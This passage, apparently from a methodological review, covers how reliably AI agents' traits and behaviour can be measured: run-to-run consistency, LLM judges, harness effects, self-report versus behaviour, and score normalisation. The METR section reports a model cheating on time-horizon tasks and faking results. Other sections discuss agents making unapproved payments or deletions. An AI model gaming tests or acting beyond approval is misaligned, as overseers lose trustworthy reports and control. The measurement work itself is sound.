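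Four models provide little support for claims about large models, and Tosato and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they suggest that language models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. How much a standard deviation of 0.3 matters depends on how much models differ and how many questions the tester averages. Suppose models' true levels on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.5. If answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability of that question is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or .74. If nine questions vary independently by that amount, their average has a reliability of .96. Answers within one conversation influence one another, so the average would probably be less reliable than this, but an unsteady answer to one question does not by itself make a trait score unreliable.

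### Drift within a conversation

A model can get similar scores in separate conversations even though its scores drift within each one. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models answer a clinical questionnaire while playing particular patients. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 independent runs gave the same answer. Five of the models then went through a neutral nine-exchange dialogue, and the scores of four rose as the conversation went on.

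Whether a score repeats over a conversation also depends on what is measured. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing assigned characters described themselves in almost the same way at the sixth and eighteenth turns. Observers' ratings of the strong and moderate characters fell over the same turns, so the models seem to have expressed those characters less as the conversation went on.

*Stick to your Role!* (2024), an older experiment, used the same kind of statistic for models as for people, which Wang and colleagues did not. Models played a population of characters, discussed different topics and answered a questionnaire about personal values. The experiment then correlated the characters' scores after one topic with their scores after another. The order of the characters' scores was less stable than people's for every model, though it was more stable for Mixtral, Qwen, Mistral and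 GPT-3.5 models than for Llama 2 and Phi.

All three experiments tested models in roles assigned by a prompt. Bai and colleagues found that simulated people became more stable as their descriptions became more detailed, so part of the drift may come from descriptions that lacked detail. These findings don't show how stable a model is without an assigned role.

### Whether agents do the same thing twice

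Agents' results on tasks also vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, then again with five paraphrases of the instructions, with faults in the tools and with changes to data formats.

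They measured outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The measure is deliberately independent of ability, so an agent scores 1 whether it succeeds or fails on all five attempts. Four successes out of five give .36 and three give .04. With only five attempts, the score tends to be a little too high, since an agent with an even chance of success on every attempt would average .20 rather than 0.

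Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and how much varied widely between models.

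The agents' overall scores may still have been reliable despite these results. For example, an agent might have an 80% chance of success on each of 165 tasks. Its total will usually be within about three percentage points of 80% (one standard deviation), so two runs of the whole benchmark will agree quite well. But it will succeed in all five attempts on only about a third of the tasks, since 0.8⁵ is .33. A profile can therefore report the overall score accurately even though the agent is too inconsistent for a customer who needs the same refund handled the same way every time. With 26 tasks, the standard deviation of the total rises to about eight points, and a single run may not rank two similar agents correctly.

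Rabanser and colleagues mostly turned off random word choice, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. They also used only one harness per benchmark, and acknowledge that other harnesses could give quite different results.

The choice of tasks is another source of error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings of agents change with which tasks are sampled and how hard they are, and that an apparent difference between agents may really be an interaction between agent and task. If K beats R on invoices but loses on travel bookings, a test made up mostly of invoices will rank K higher, however often the firm reruns it.

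### The grader and the scoring rule

Many profiles use a language model, called a judge, to score open-ended answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used generalisability theory to measure how much of a benchmark score comes from the system being tested and how much from the judge. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt set-ups) on a scale from 0 to 5. Each judge scored every answer three times.

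Differences between systems accounted for less than 5% of the variance in individual scores on two of the four sets of questions. Such a small share need not matter, because averaging over many questions removes much of the rest. But it cannot remove a judge's bias for or against particular systems, which comes back with every question. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can only approach

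*V*(system) / [*V*(system) + *V*(system × judge)],

where the last term is the variance from such biases. This is the same trap as thirty runs of one wording, with the judge in place of the wording.

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversation tasks, Anand puts this ceiling at .60. But the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rises to just under the .80 that testers conventionally ask for, and the other three sets meet that threshold. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends partly on which judges the tester accepts, and Anand found no published work on which ones those should be.

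How the question was put to the judges mattered even more than the number of judges. When judges chose the better of two answers, in both orders, the ceiling was .986 and one judge was enough. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but testers can balance the order to address this bias.

A repeated run can also return a saved copy of an earlier response instead of a new one. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first did this in 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Few researchers would have a chance to notice this problem. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only about one in five said whether the evaluation had run more than once.

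A score can change with the scoring rule even when the behaviour stays the same. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

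More runs would narrow the uncertainty around each of the three figures, but the figures would still differ. Cheating on a test is a propensity, and the time horizon is supposed to measure an ability, so any single figure depends on a decision about how cheating should affect the measure of ability. Someone choosing an agent for long jobs would learn more from the share of attempts that involved cheating and the success rate in the other attempts, because an agent that fakes its results is no use for those jobs even if the tests count the results as successes.

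### Model, harness or deployed system

The harness can change a score as much as the scoring rule can. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like tasks whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others.

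Both figures can be right, because they describe different things. The standard harness holds the surrounding software constant, so its score reflects the model more closely. The other score describes a combination of model and software that a customer might use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes Google DeepMind's ten-faculty profile, argues for testing whole systems, since developers often do not disclose the components and a bare model may behave quite differently from the product. It admits that, awkwardly, a model then appears to become more intelligent when given a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

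Tools can also change what a test measures. If an agent can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools as the systems they are compared with.

Using the same harness for every model can still favor some models over others. In an invented example, model A scores 60 in one harness and 98 in another, while model B scores 70 and 75. B scores higher in the first harness and A in the second, so two laboratories that each used a different harness would rank the models in opposite orders. A tester who wants to rank the models themselves has to sample several harnesses, as with wordings. If the variance in how harnesses shift models relative to one another equals the variance in the models' average scores, reliability is at most 1/(1 + 1) = .50 with one harness and 1/(1 + ¼) = .80 with four.

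For a buyer, the same variation isn't error, because the firm will use K in one particular harness and needs to know how K behaves there. It should therefore test K in that harness.

Personality scores also appear to depend on the software around the model. *PTCBENCH* (2026) compared plain models with agents built in two frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL. Under neutral conditions, trait scores were steady over five trials. When the prompt placed the system in different locations, the plain models' scores varied within a limited range, but the AutoGen agents' conscientiousness scores fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The CAMEL agents typically lost about 4 to 6 points on conscientiousness and extraversion. The neutral trials alone would not have revealed that the AutoGen agents were less stable.

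### Traits and situations

Psychologists long disagreed about whether people behave consistently enough across situations to justify describing them by traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that they mostly do not. A person who is punctual at work may be late for friends, and measures of the same trait taken in different situations seldom correlated much above .30. Mischel concluded that behaviour depends heavily on the situation and that broad traits predict it poorly.

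Seymour Epstein replied that both Mischel's critics and his supporters expected too much of single observations. One act is like one item on a test. A person's average behaviour over many occasions is far more stable, and correlates well with their average over another set of occasions.

Mischel and Epstein can both be right about the same data. In the invented example above, two single observations in different situations and wordings correlate only .20, the kind of low figure that struck Mischel. The average over ten wordings and twenty situations has a reliability of .83, as Epstein would have predicted. But averaging only improves the estimate of the trait and doesn't make a single episode depend more on it, so the average still correlates only about .41 with what a model does in one new episode and explains about 17% of the variation there.

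Mischel's argument is a reason not to test a fixed axis such as caution in one situation and draw conclusions about another. Epstein's argument supports using the axis if the score comes from many situations and is used to predict long-run behaviour. The firm might reasonably use an averaged score to estimate how many unapproved payments K will make in a year. But the score would be a poor guide to whether K will ask before making the next payment, and an agent with a good average can still, on rare occasions, do something very harmful.

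Mischel later took a different position with Yuichi Shoda. According to Wang and colleagues, the two described personality as a system in which different situations set off different patterns of behaviour. One child may become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, and another may do the reverse, even though their average aggression can be the same. The children differ in which situations make them aggressive, and if that pattern recurs week after week, it is as much a part of their personalities as any average.

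The firm could find such a pattern in results it already has. Suppose K's 50 risky tasks were 25 payments and 25 deletions, and K asked first in 23 of the payments and 12 of the deletions. Another agent asked first in 12 of the payments and 23 of the deletions. Both have a caution score of 70%, but a firm that worries about money would want K, and one that worries about its records would want the other agent. In generalisability theory, this difference would be part of *V*(situation) and count as error. Under Mischel and Shoda's account, it belongs in the profile, perhaps as separate scores for payments and deletions.

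The evidence that language models have stable patterns of this kind is still slight. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) applies the idea to models by treating a trait as something that can look different in each situation. Agreeableness, for example, might appear as reassurance in one conversation and as compromise in another. This is a good reason to score the function of a response rather than its wording. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that questions on the same topic produced similar activity in the parts of a model that the researchers linked to personality. The similarity might only reflect the shared subject matter, and the statistical method searches for whatever separates the topics.

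The firm could run a more direct, behavioural test by writing 25 new payment tasks and 25 new deletion tasks, with fresh wordings, and checking whether K again asks about payments but not about deletions. If it does, two scores will describe K better than one. If the gap disappears, it probably arose by chance in the first 50 tasks, and the firm should go back to the average.

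## Whether self-described traits predict behaviour

The firm measured K's caution by giving it 50 office tasks and counting how often it asked before acting. Asking K how cautious it is would have been much quicker, but that would work only if K's description of itself matches what it does.

Most earlier tests of whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour used questionnaires written for people. A poor match is hard to interpret, because the Big Five may be the wrong traits for describing how language models differ. Models might describe themselves quite accurately if asked about habits they actually have.

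### A questionnaire about models' own habits

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 questions about habits such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests and agreeing with users. In 240 questions, the model rated a statement about itself from 1 to 5. In the other 60, it chose one of four responses to a described situation. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

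Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five axes, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted them best. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with enthusiasm. Deference covers keeping to the request and withholding judgement. Guardedness covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, boldness covers originality and confidence, and verbosity covers unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help. The number of axes was partly a judgement, since parallel analysis suggested 19 factors. The scores were still very reliable, with alphas from .930 to .974 and correlations of at least .965 between the first 15 runs and the other 15.

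Contreras wrote both statements and scenarios for the same 12 tendencies, but the models' scores on the two formats were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, two methods of measuring one trait should agree, so at least one format must have been a poor measure. Contreras compared only the statements with behaviour, so it is unknown whether the scenarios would have predicted it better.

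For the behavioural criterion, each model answered 20 everyday requests five times, which gave 2,500 responses. Four requests targeted each axis. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, invites bold opinions but doesn't require them. Three large models judged the responses on all five axes, but none rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the responses.

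| Axis | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Ceiling for self-report and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .56 |
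| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

Human and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions barely matched the human ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

### How a noisy criterion limits a correlation

A low correlation between self-report and people's ratings could also mean that the ratings are poor. Two people often disagreed about the same response. Averaging each model's ratings (a median of 37 per model) removes some of this noise but not all of it.

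To estimate how much remained, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves, correlated the two halves across the 25 models, and adjusted for the smaller number of ratings in each half. For guardedness, this gave a reliability of .62, so about 62% of the variance in the ratings reflects stable differences between models and the rest is noise. Suppose a self-report measured the stable differences perfectly. It would explain 62% of the variance in the ratings, and because the share explained is the square of the correlation, it would correlate √.62 = .79 with them. Self-report scores also contain a little noise, so the general formula is

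observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-report × reliability of criterion).

The self-report scores for guardedness have a reliability of .975, which lowers the ceiling on the observed correlation from .79 to .78. The observed correlation was −.14, and dividing it by .78 gives an estimated true correlation of −.18. Noise in the ratings would shrink a strong positive correlation, but it probably wouldn't make it slightly negative. Even the upper end of the 95% interval, .16, is about a fifth of the ceiling.

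This correction deals only with random error, though. If most of the requests gave models no reason to be guarded, people's ratings could be reliable but mostly reflect something other than guardedness. Only four of the 20 requests targeted guardedness, and on those four self-report correlated +.35 with people's ratings (95% interval −.05 to .62). Contreras treats this result as a hypothesis to test, since each model had few ratings on those requests. An earlier version of the analysis had found a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error in the questionnaire.

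Verbosity looks better, with a correlation of .40 (71% of the ceiling), but the 95% interval runs from −.18 to .70. Within individual requests, self-reported verbosity was positively related to people's ratings in 13 of 20 cases. Models that rated themselves as more verbose did not write noticeably more words (.12), though they did make somewhat more offers to continue (.35). The questionnaire may therefore measure a tendency to add unrequested extras rather than length.

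With only 25 models, the five correlations between self-reports and people's ratings are all imprecise. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models, and models from the same developer are not independent. The average of the five correlations, .09, is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. This rules out a moderate average correlation, though the correlation on any one axis could still be moderate.

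### Why model judges can mislead

On responsiveness, self-report correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. A developer who used only model judges would conclude that the questionnaire predicts this kind of behaviour reasonably well. Adding more judges and checking that they agree would not reveal the problem if they all share a bias.

One possible explanation is that training gives models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model might use that idea when describing itself, and other models might use it when judging its answers, while people look for something else. Response length, formatting and exclamation marks do not account for the result. When Contreras adjusted for them, the correlation between self-report and judges rose to .67. (On verbosity, by contrast, the judges relied heavily on length. Their ratings correlated .87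 with word counts, compared with .44 for people.)

The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. The difference between the correlation with the judges' scores (.53) and the correlation with people's scores (.18) is statistically significant on its own (*p* = .042), but would not be after correcting for testing five axes. People's scores are also noisier, because people rated about 12 responses per model and the judges rated 100. Adjusting for noise raises the correlation with people's scores to .26, which narrows the gap.

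Contreras also checked whether a single quality could explain all three sets of scores. Suppose its loadings are *a* on self-report, *b* on the judges' ratings and *c* on people's ratings, all between 0 and 1. Self-report and people's ratings should then correlate *ac*, which is at least as large as the product of the other two correlations, (*ab*)(*bc*) = *ab*²*c*. The observed correlation is .18, lower than the product of about .32. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.36 to .07, which includes zero, so a single quality plus chance remains possible.

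Using language models to check other models' self-descriptions is risky when nobody knows which habits the two groups share. Having people rate a sample of the same responses would show whether the model judges are a good substitute for human raters.

### Behavioural tasks and persona prompts

Contreras compared self-reports with ratings of everyday answers, whereas Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared them with the choices models made in tasks from psychology. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals.

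| Behaviour | What the model did | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some earned points and others lost them | Willingness to turn over more cards |
| Stereotyping | Matched terms for two social groups with contrasting words such as "good" and "bad" | Preference for one group |
| Epistemic honesty | Answered factual questions, half with invented details, and stated its confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
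| Self-reflective honesty | Reviewed its answers and stated its confidence again | Gap between the two confidence ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing view | Whether it changed its answer to agree |

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of most associations between traits and behaviour. For example, they expected more agreeable models to be more sycophantic and models with more self-regulation to take fewer risks. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and only 52% of those went in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance.

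Larger models did somewhat better. When Han and colleagues counted all associations, significant or not, 64% were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. The smaller Llama and Qwen models scored between 43% and 50%.

Despite these results, the self-reports may contain some information about behaviour. Chance alone would make only about 5% of associations significant, so some of the 24% may be real but run in directions that psychologists would not expect from people. If such an association appeared again in new data, someone could use it to predict what a model will do.

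The percentages for individual models also cover less than a buyer would want to know. Han and colleagues gave each model every test 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness. They then checked whether a model behaved differently when it described itself differently. A buyer comparing two models wants to know whether the one that describes itself as more agreeable is also more sycophantic. If each model describes itself in nearly the same way every time, the descriptions could fail Han and colleagues' test and still be useful for that comparison.

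In another experiment, Han and colleagues prompted the models to adopt an agreeable or self-regulated persona, then tested whether they could identify the runs that had used the persona from either the questionnaire answers or the behaviour. The runs were easy to identify from the questionnaire answers. With the other traits held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used the agreeable persona by at least 36, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. One wording of the agreeable persona significantly affected sycophancy, but the others had less effect or none. The self-regulated persona did not reliably change risk-taking.

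Other studies have found larger effects. Serapio-García and colleagues showed that a prompted personality can carry over from questionnaire answers to social media posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave personality files to agents on a social network. The Explainer averaged 261 words per post and the Oracle averaged 9, while the Contrarian contradicted others most often. These are large differences in behaviour, but the Oracle's file told it to speak rarely, so its short posts mainly show that it followed instructions.

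*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) found that prompts also changed the outcome of discussions. In a survival task, agents with a highly agreeable persona reached agreement 90% of the time, compared with 70% for disagreeable ones. The difference for extraversion was larger, at 80% and 40%. Personas can therefore affect decisions as well as style, at least when the decision is close to what the prompt describes. Reaching agreement is closer to the ordinary meaning of "agreeable" than changing a moral judgement under pressure is, since an agreeable person can disagree politely.

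### Questionnaires and response probabilities

An open-ended answer is only one sample of what a model might have written. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead looked at the probabilities that eight open models assigned to different replies. It used 104 real questions, such as whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and each question had five possible replies.

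To link the replies to traits, the researchers used data from 681 people who had filled in questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if more agreeable people tended to identify with it. A model's agreeableness score was the average log probability it assigned to such replies. They scored the other four personality traits and ten values, such as power and benevolence, in the same way.

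Rankings of a model's traits by the 44-item and 10-item Big Five inventories had an average correlation of .77. Rankings based on response probabilities correlated only .26 with those from the longer inventory and .11 with those from the shorter one. The results for values were similar. Two questionnaires correlated .74 with each other, but only about .30 with response probabilities. A ranking of five traits can change a lot by chance, and the correlations between response probabilities and the longer Big Five inventory ranged from −.50 to .90 across the eight models.

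On the 44-item inventory, the trait that an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with the 9% expected from random labels. In the response probabilities, the traits explained no more variation than random labels would. The models did not favour agreeable replies across many different situations, the way a generally agreeable model would.

This result calls for caution because a reply's probability depends on more than its attitude. Longer or unusually worded replies are less probable. Song, Choi and colleagues found that the questionnaires and response probabilities still disagreed after they adjusted for length. Other people's ratings of the replies did cluster by value, so the replies do express the values to some extent. But the clustering was weak, with values explaining 8.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with the 2.3% that random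 labels would explain. Differences in phrasing could easily hide a pattern of that size in a model's probabilities.

### Self-reports and agents at work

All the criteria so far come from short texts or simple choices, usually a single reply. An agent that does a long task with tools takes many actions, and its average behaviour might match its self-description better than a single reply does. Epstein found a similar pattern in people, whose traits predict their average behaviour better than their individual acts. Two studies from September 2026 tested agents on long tasks with tools.

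In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models do 86 everyday tasks in which they could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. A language model classified each agent's behaviour on 23 axes, such as whether the agent asks questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. Its classifications agreed with human annotators' about 84% of the time.

Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each axis. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% expected from random choice. The match rate ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Unreliable records of behaviour are unlikely to explain the mismatches. When Song, Yang and colleagues built a profile from half the tasks, its closest match among profiles from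 the other half belonged to the same model about 90% of the time.

This is a positive result, but random choice is an easy standard to beat. The models' profiles were quite similar overall, so a model could do fairly well by describing what assistants usually do. For example, if 13 of 14 models usually state their assumptions and all 14 say they do, 13 of the answers are correct, but the answers don't help a buyer identify the exception. A stricter test would be whether a model's answers match its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour.

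The same distinction helps reconcile this result with Contreras's. Song, Yang and colleagues found that models could name their own usual behaviour moderately well, whereas Contreras found that self-reports were poor at putting models in the right order.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 27,803 existing runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, on tasks such as software engineering, research and tool use. A language model labelled what the agent did at each step, and a word-counting program measured how it wrote. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the results for task and harness, then kept only features that were stable within tasks, carried over between tasks and differed between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six axes, two for what agents do ("planful" and "deliberate") and four for how they write ("talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and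 "absolutist").

These axes had almost no relation to the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The correlations averaged .11 in absolute value. The reported *p*-values imply a sample of about 65 models, and completely unrelated scores would average about .10 in a sample that size. Self-reported extraversion correlated .07 with the energetic axis, and conscientiousness correlated .12 with the planful one. In people, traits usually correlate about .30 with matching behaviour, according to Zhao and colleagues.

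The axes match only loosely, however. Zhao and colleagues define an energetic agent as one that writes phrases such as "let me check" and "great", a responsible agent as one that uses words like "we" and "please", and a planful agent as one that keeps stating what it will do next. Stating a plan doesn't show whether the agent follows it. Meyer and colleagues also found that models' Big Five scores mostly reflect how readily the models agree with statements. The result is therefore good evidence against using a Big Five questionnaire to predict how an agent will work, but weaker evidence against asking an agent directly about its habits.

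### Why descriptions and conduct differ

One explanation is that training changes what models say about themselves without changing their conduct in the same way. Song, Choi and colleagues tested this by comparing four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, questionnaire scores for socially desirable traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores from response probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. Tuning changed the response probabilities in broadly similar ways across the four pairs, but the values affected were different from those that changed on the questionnaires.

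Models may also recognise what a questionnaire is testing and answer accordingly. Song, Choi and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value. The models scored .69 to .83 on average for questionnaire items, where 1 is perfect, but only .09 for the realistic replies. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make them less obvious, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the 44-item Big Five inventory, the share of variation explained by the traits fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. The drop on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain.

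The two explanations may be connected. Instruction tuning made answers cluster more strongly by value on the original values questionnaire, but not on the rewritten, less obvious items. Tuning may therefore teach models how to respond to particular values once they recognise them. This hypothesis is promising but not established, since it rests on only four pairs of models. The rewritten items also agreed somewhat better with response probabilities, so better wording might close part of the gap.

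Some of the weak results must be due to poor choices of behaviour to test the traits against. Contreras scored guardedness mostly from requests that had nothing to do with it, Han and colleagues based their expectations on people, and Zhao and colleagues tested conscientiousness against a habit of announcing plans. But these choices are unlikely to explain all the weak results. People and model judges could see differences that Contreras's questionnaire did not detect, and Song, Yang and colleagues asked about the same behaviour that they observed.

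Researchers may eventually be able to look for traits in a model's internal activity. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits open models using "persona vectors", directions in that activity associated with particular traits. It finds little room to steer nine traits relevant to agents, including autonomy, curiosity and adaptability, perhaps because training already encourages them. Comparing the activity behind a model's self-description with the activity behind its actions could help test the explanations above, but researchers would still need to check the traits found this way against behaviour.

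For now, the firm should not replace its 50 tasks with a questionnaire, although K's answers could help it decide what to test next. If K answers that it confirms every payment but deletes duplicate records without asking, the firm can add more duplicates to its next deletion tasks and check whether K deletes them without asking.

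## What normalisation does to comparisons

Even if the firm's scores for K are repeatable and predict how K behaves, the firm still has to normalise them before it can compare or combine them. This usually takes one subtraction and one division, and papers often leave it to an appendix. But the tester's choice of numbers to subtract and divide by can determine which of two agents ranks higher.

### Five ways to rescale a score

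In these formulas, *x* is an agent's raw score on one axis.

| Method | Formula | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Position between the worst and best agents in the comparison |
| z-score | (*x* − mean) / standard deviation | Distance from the reference group's mean, in standard deviations |
| Percentile | 100 × members scoring below *x* / all members | Share of the reference group that the agent outperforms |
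| Fixed bounds | (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) | Position between two values that the tester chose |
| Scaling within a profile | (*x* − agent's own mean) / agent's own standard deviation | How this axis compares with the same agent's other axes |

The firm used z-scores for K, with agents P, Q, R and S as the reference group. When a lower raw score is better, as with errors, testers reverse the scale. For example, *Socio-Foundation* (2026), which simulates individual people's behaviour, uses (*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*) for such measures.

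The first four methods never reverse the order of two agents on a single axis, although percentiles can turn a small difference into a tie. Most problems come from comparing or combining axes.

### How a third agent can change the winner

In an invented example, a tester scores three agents on reasoning (the percentage of problems solved) and caution (the percentage of risky tasks in which the agent asked first).

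| Agent | Reasoning | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 30 |

The reasoning scores run from 50 to 80, so min–max scaling gives A a score of 1 and B a score of (60 − 50)/30, or 0.33. The caution scores run from 30 to 55, which gives A 0.40 and B 1. A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.67, so A is ahead.

The tester then adds D, a weak agent that scores 20 on reasoning and 35 on caution. Reasoning now runs from 20 to 80, so B's normalised reasoning score doubles to (60 − 20)/60, or 0.67. The other three normalised scores for A and B stay the same. B's average rises to 0.83 while A's stays at 0.70, so B is now ahead, although neither agent has changed.

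When we compare two agents, the number that the tester subtracted cancels out, so only the divisors affect which agent ranks higher. If the tester divides reasoning by *s*₁ and caution by *s*₂ and then takes a plain average, one point of caution counts as much as *s*₁/*s*₂ points of reasoning. B scores 20 points lower than A on reasoning and 15 points higher on caution, so B ranks higher whenever *s*₁/*s*₂ is greater than 20/15, or about 1.33.

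| Scaling | A's average | B's average | Worth of one caution point, in reasoning points | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max, without D | 0.70 | 0.67 | 30/25 = 1.20 | A |
| Min–max, with D | 0.70 | 0.83 | 60/25 = 2.40 | B |
| z-scores, without D | 0.59 | 0.52 | 12.5/10.3 = 1.21 | A |
| z-scores, with D | 0.64 | 0.97 | 21.7/9.4 = 2.31 | B |
| Fixed bounds, 0–100 on both axes | 0.60 | 0.575 | 100/100 = 1.00 | A |
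| Fixed bounds, 0–100 and 0–60 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 100/60 = 1.67 | B |

The z-scores reverse for the same reason as the min–max scores. D's low reasoning score raises the standard deviation of the reasoning scores from 12.5 to 21.7, so each point of reasoning adds less to the z-score.

Fixed bounds keep D from affecting how A and B compare, but they also determine how much a difference on one axis counts relative to a difference on another. A tester could reasonably think that asking first in more than 60% of risky tasks would be excessive, and so treat 60 as full marks. The last row uses that bound, which changes the winner.

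The right exchange rate between reasoning and caution depends on what the agent will do, and a buyer can consider that directly. With min–max scaling or z-scores, the rate depends instead on which agents are in the comparison, so a supplier that controls the list could choose the winner. For example, it could leave out D and add an agent that scores 55 on reasoning and 0 on caution, which would put A ahead by 0.86 to 0.67.

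Some comparisons do not depend on the exchange rate between the axes. A scores higher than C on both axes, so A ranks higher at any rate. Similarly, some pairs of systems kept their order however Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agency levels were spaced.

### Ranks and outliers

Replacing scores with ranks does not solve the problem. In *Absolute Ranking*, Jing and Liu (2024) constructed a case with 500 problems on which lower scores are better. Algorithm A scores 1 on the first 100 problems and B scores 99. On the other 400, A scores 99 and B scores 98. When they are compared alongside one worse algorithm, B wins with an average rank of 1.2 to A's 1.8. After 97 more algorithms join, most of them scoring between A and B on the first 100 problems, A wins with an average rank of 79.4 to B's 98.2. Both results are statistically significant.

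In the small comparison, ranks treat A's 98-point wins and its one-point losses the same. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also point out that ranks ignore the distances between models. In Jing and Liu's case, the extra algorithms happen to make the ranks reflect those distances, because they score between A and B. Jing and Liu found the same reversal with a statistical model that estimates each algorithm's strength from its wins and losses. With the extra algorithms included, the estimated probability that B beats A fell from 80% to less than 0.1%.

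Min–max scaling keeps the relative distances between scores but depends heavily on the worst score. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested 10 open models as data science agents on four prediction tasks with three time limits. For each combination of task and time limit, it rescaled the models' median scores so that the best became 1 and the worst became 0. One task was to predict which customers would leave a bank, where a perfect score was 1. With the longest time limit, the best median was 0.928 and many others were close, but one was only 0.813. If that was the lowest, a model with 0.920 would receive (0.920 − 0.813)/(0.928 − 0.813), or 0.93. Without the weak model, 0.920 might be the lowest score and would receive 0.

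The opposite distortion occurs when all the models do about equally well. On another of Pinchuk's tasks, the lowest error was 0.056190, and many models came within a few ten-thousandths of it. If all ten had been that close, min–max scaling would have spread their scores from 0 to 1, even if the gap between the best and worst was smaller than the difference between two runs of the same model. Pinchuk notes that the scores are relative to the range of performance in each setting. A reader who sees only the final leaderboard can't tell which gaps were large before scaling.

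Dividing by the best score has a similar weakness. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares harnesses this way, acknowledges that the best scores can change with the set of candidates. A new harness that beats the best score with one model can therefore lower the older harnesses' normalised scores with that model.

### Choosing fixed bounds

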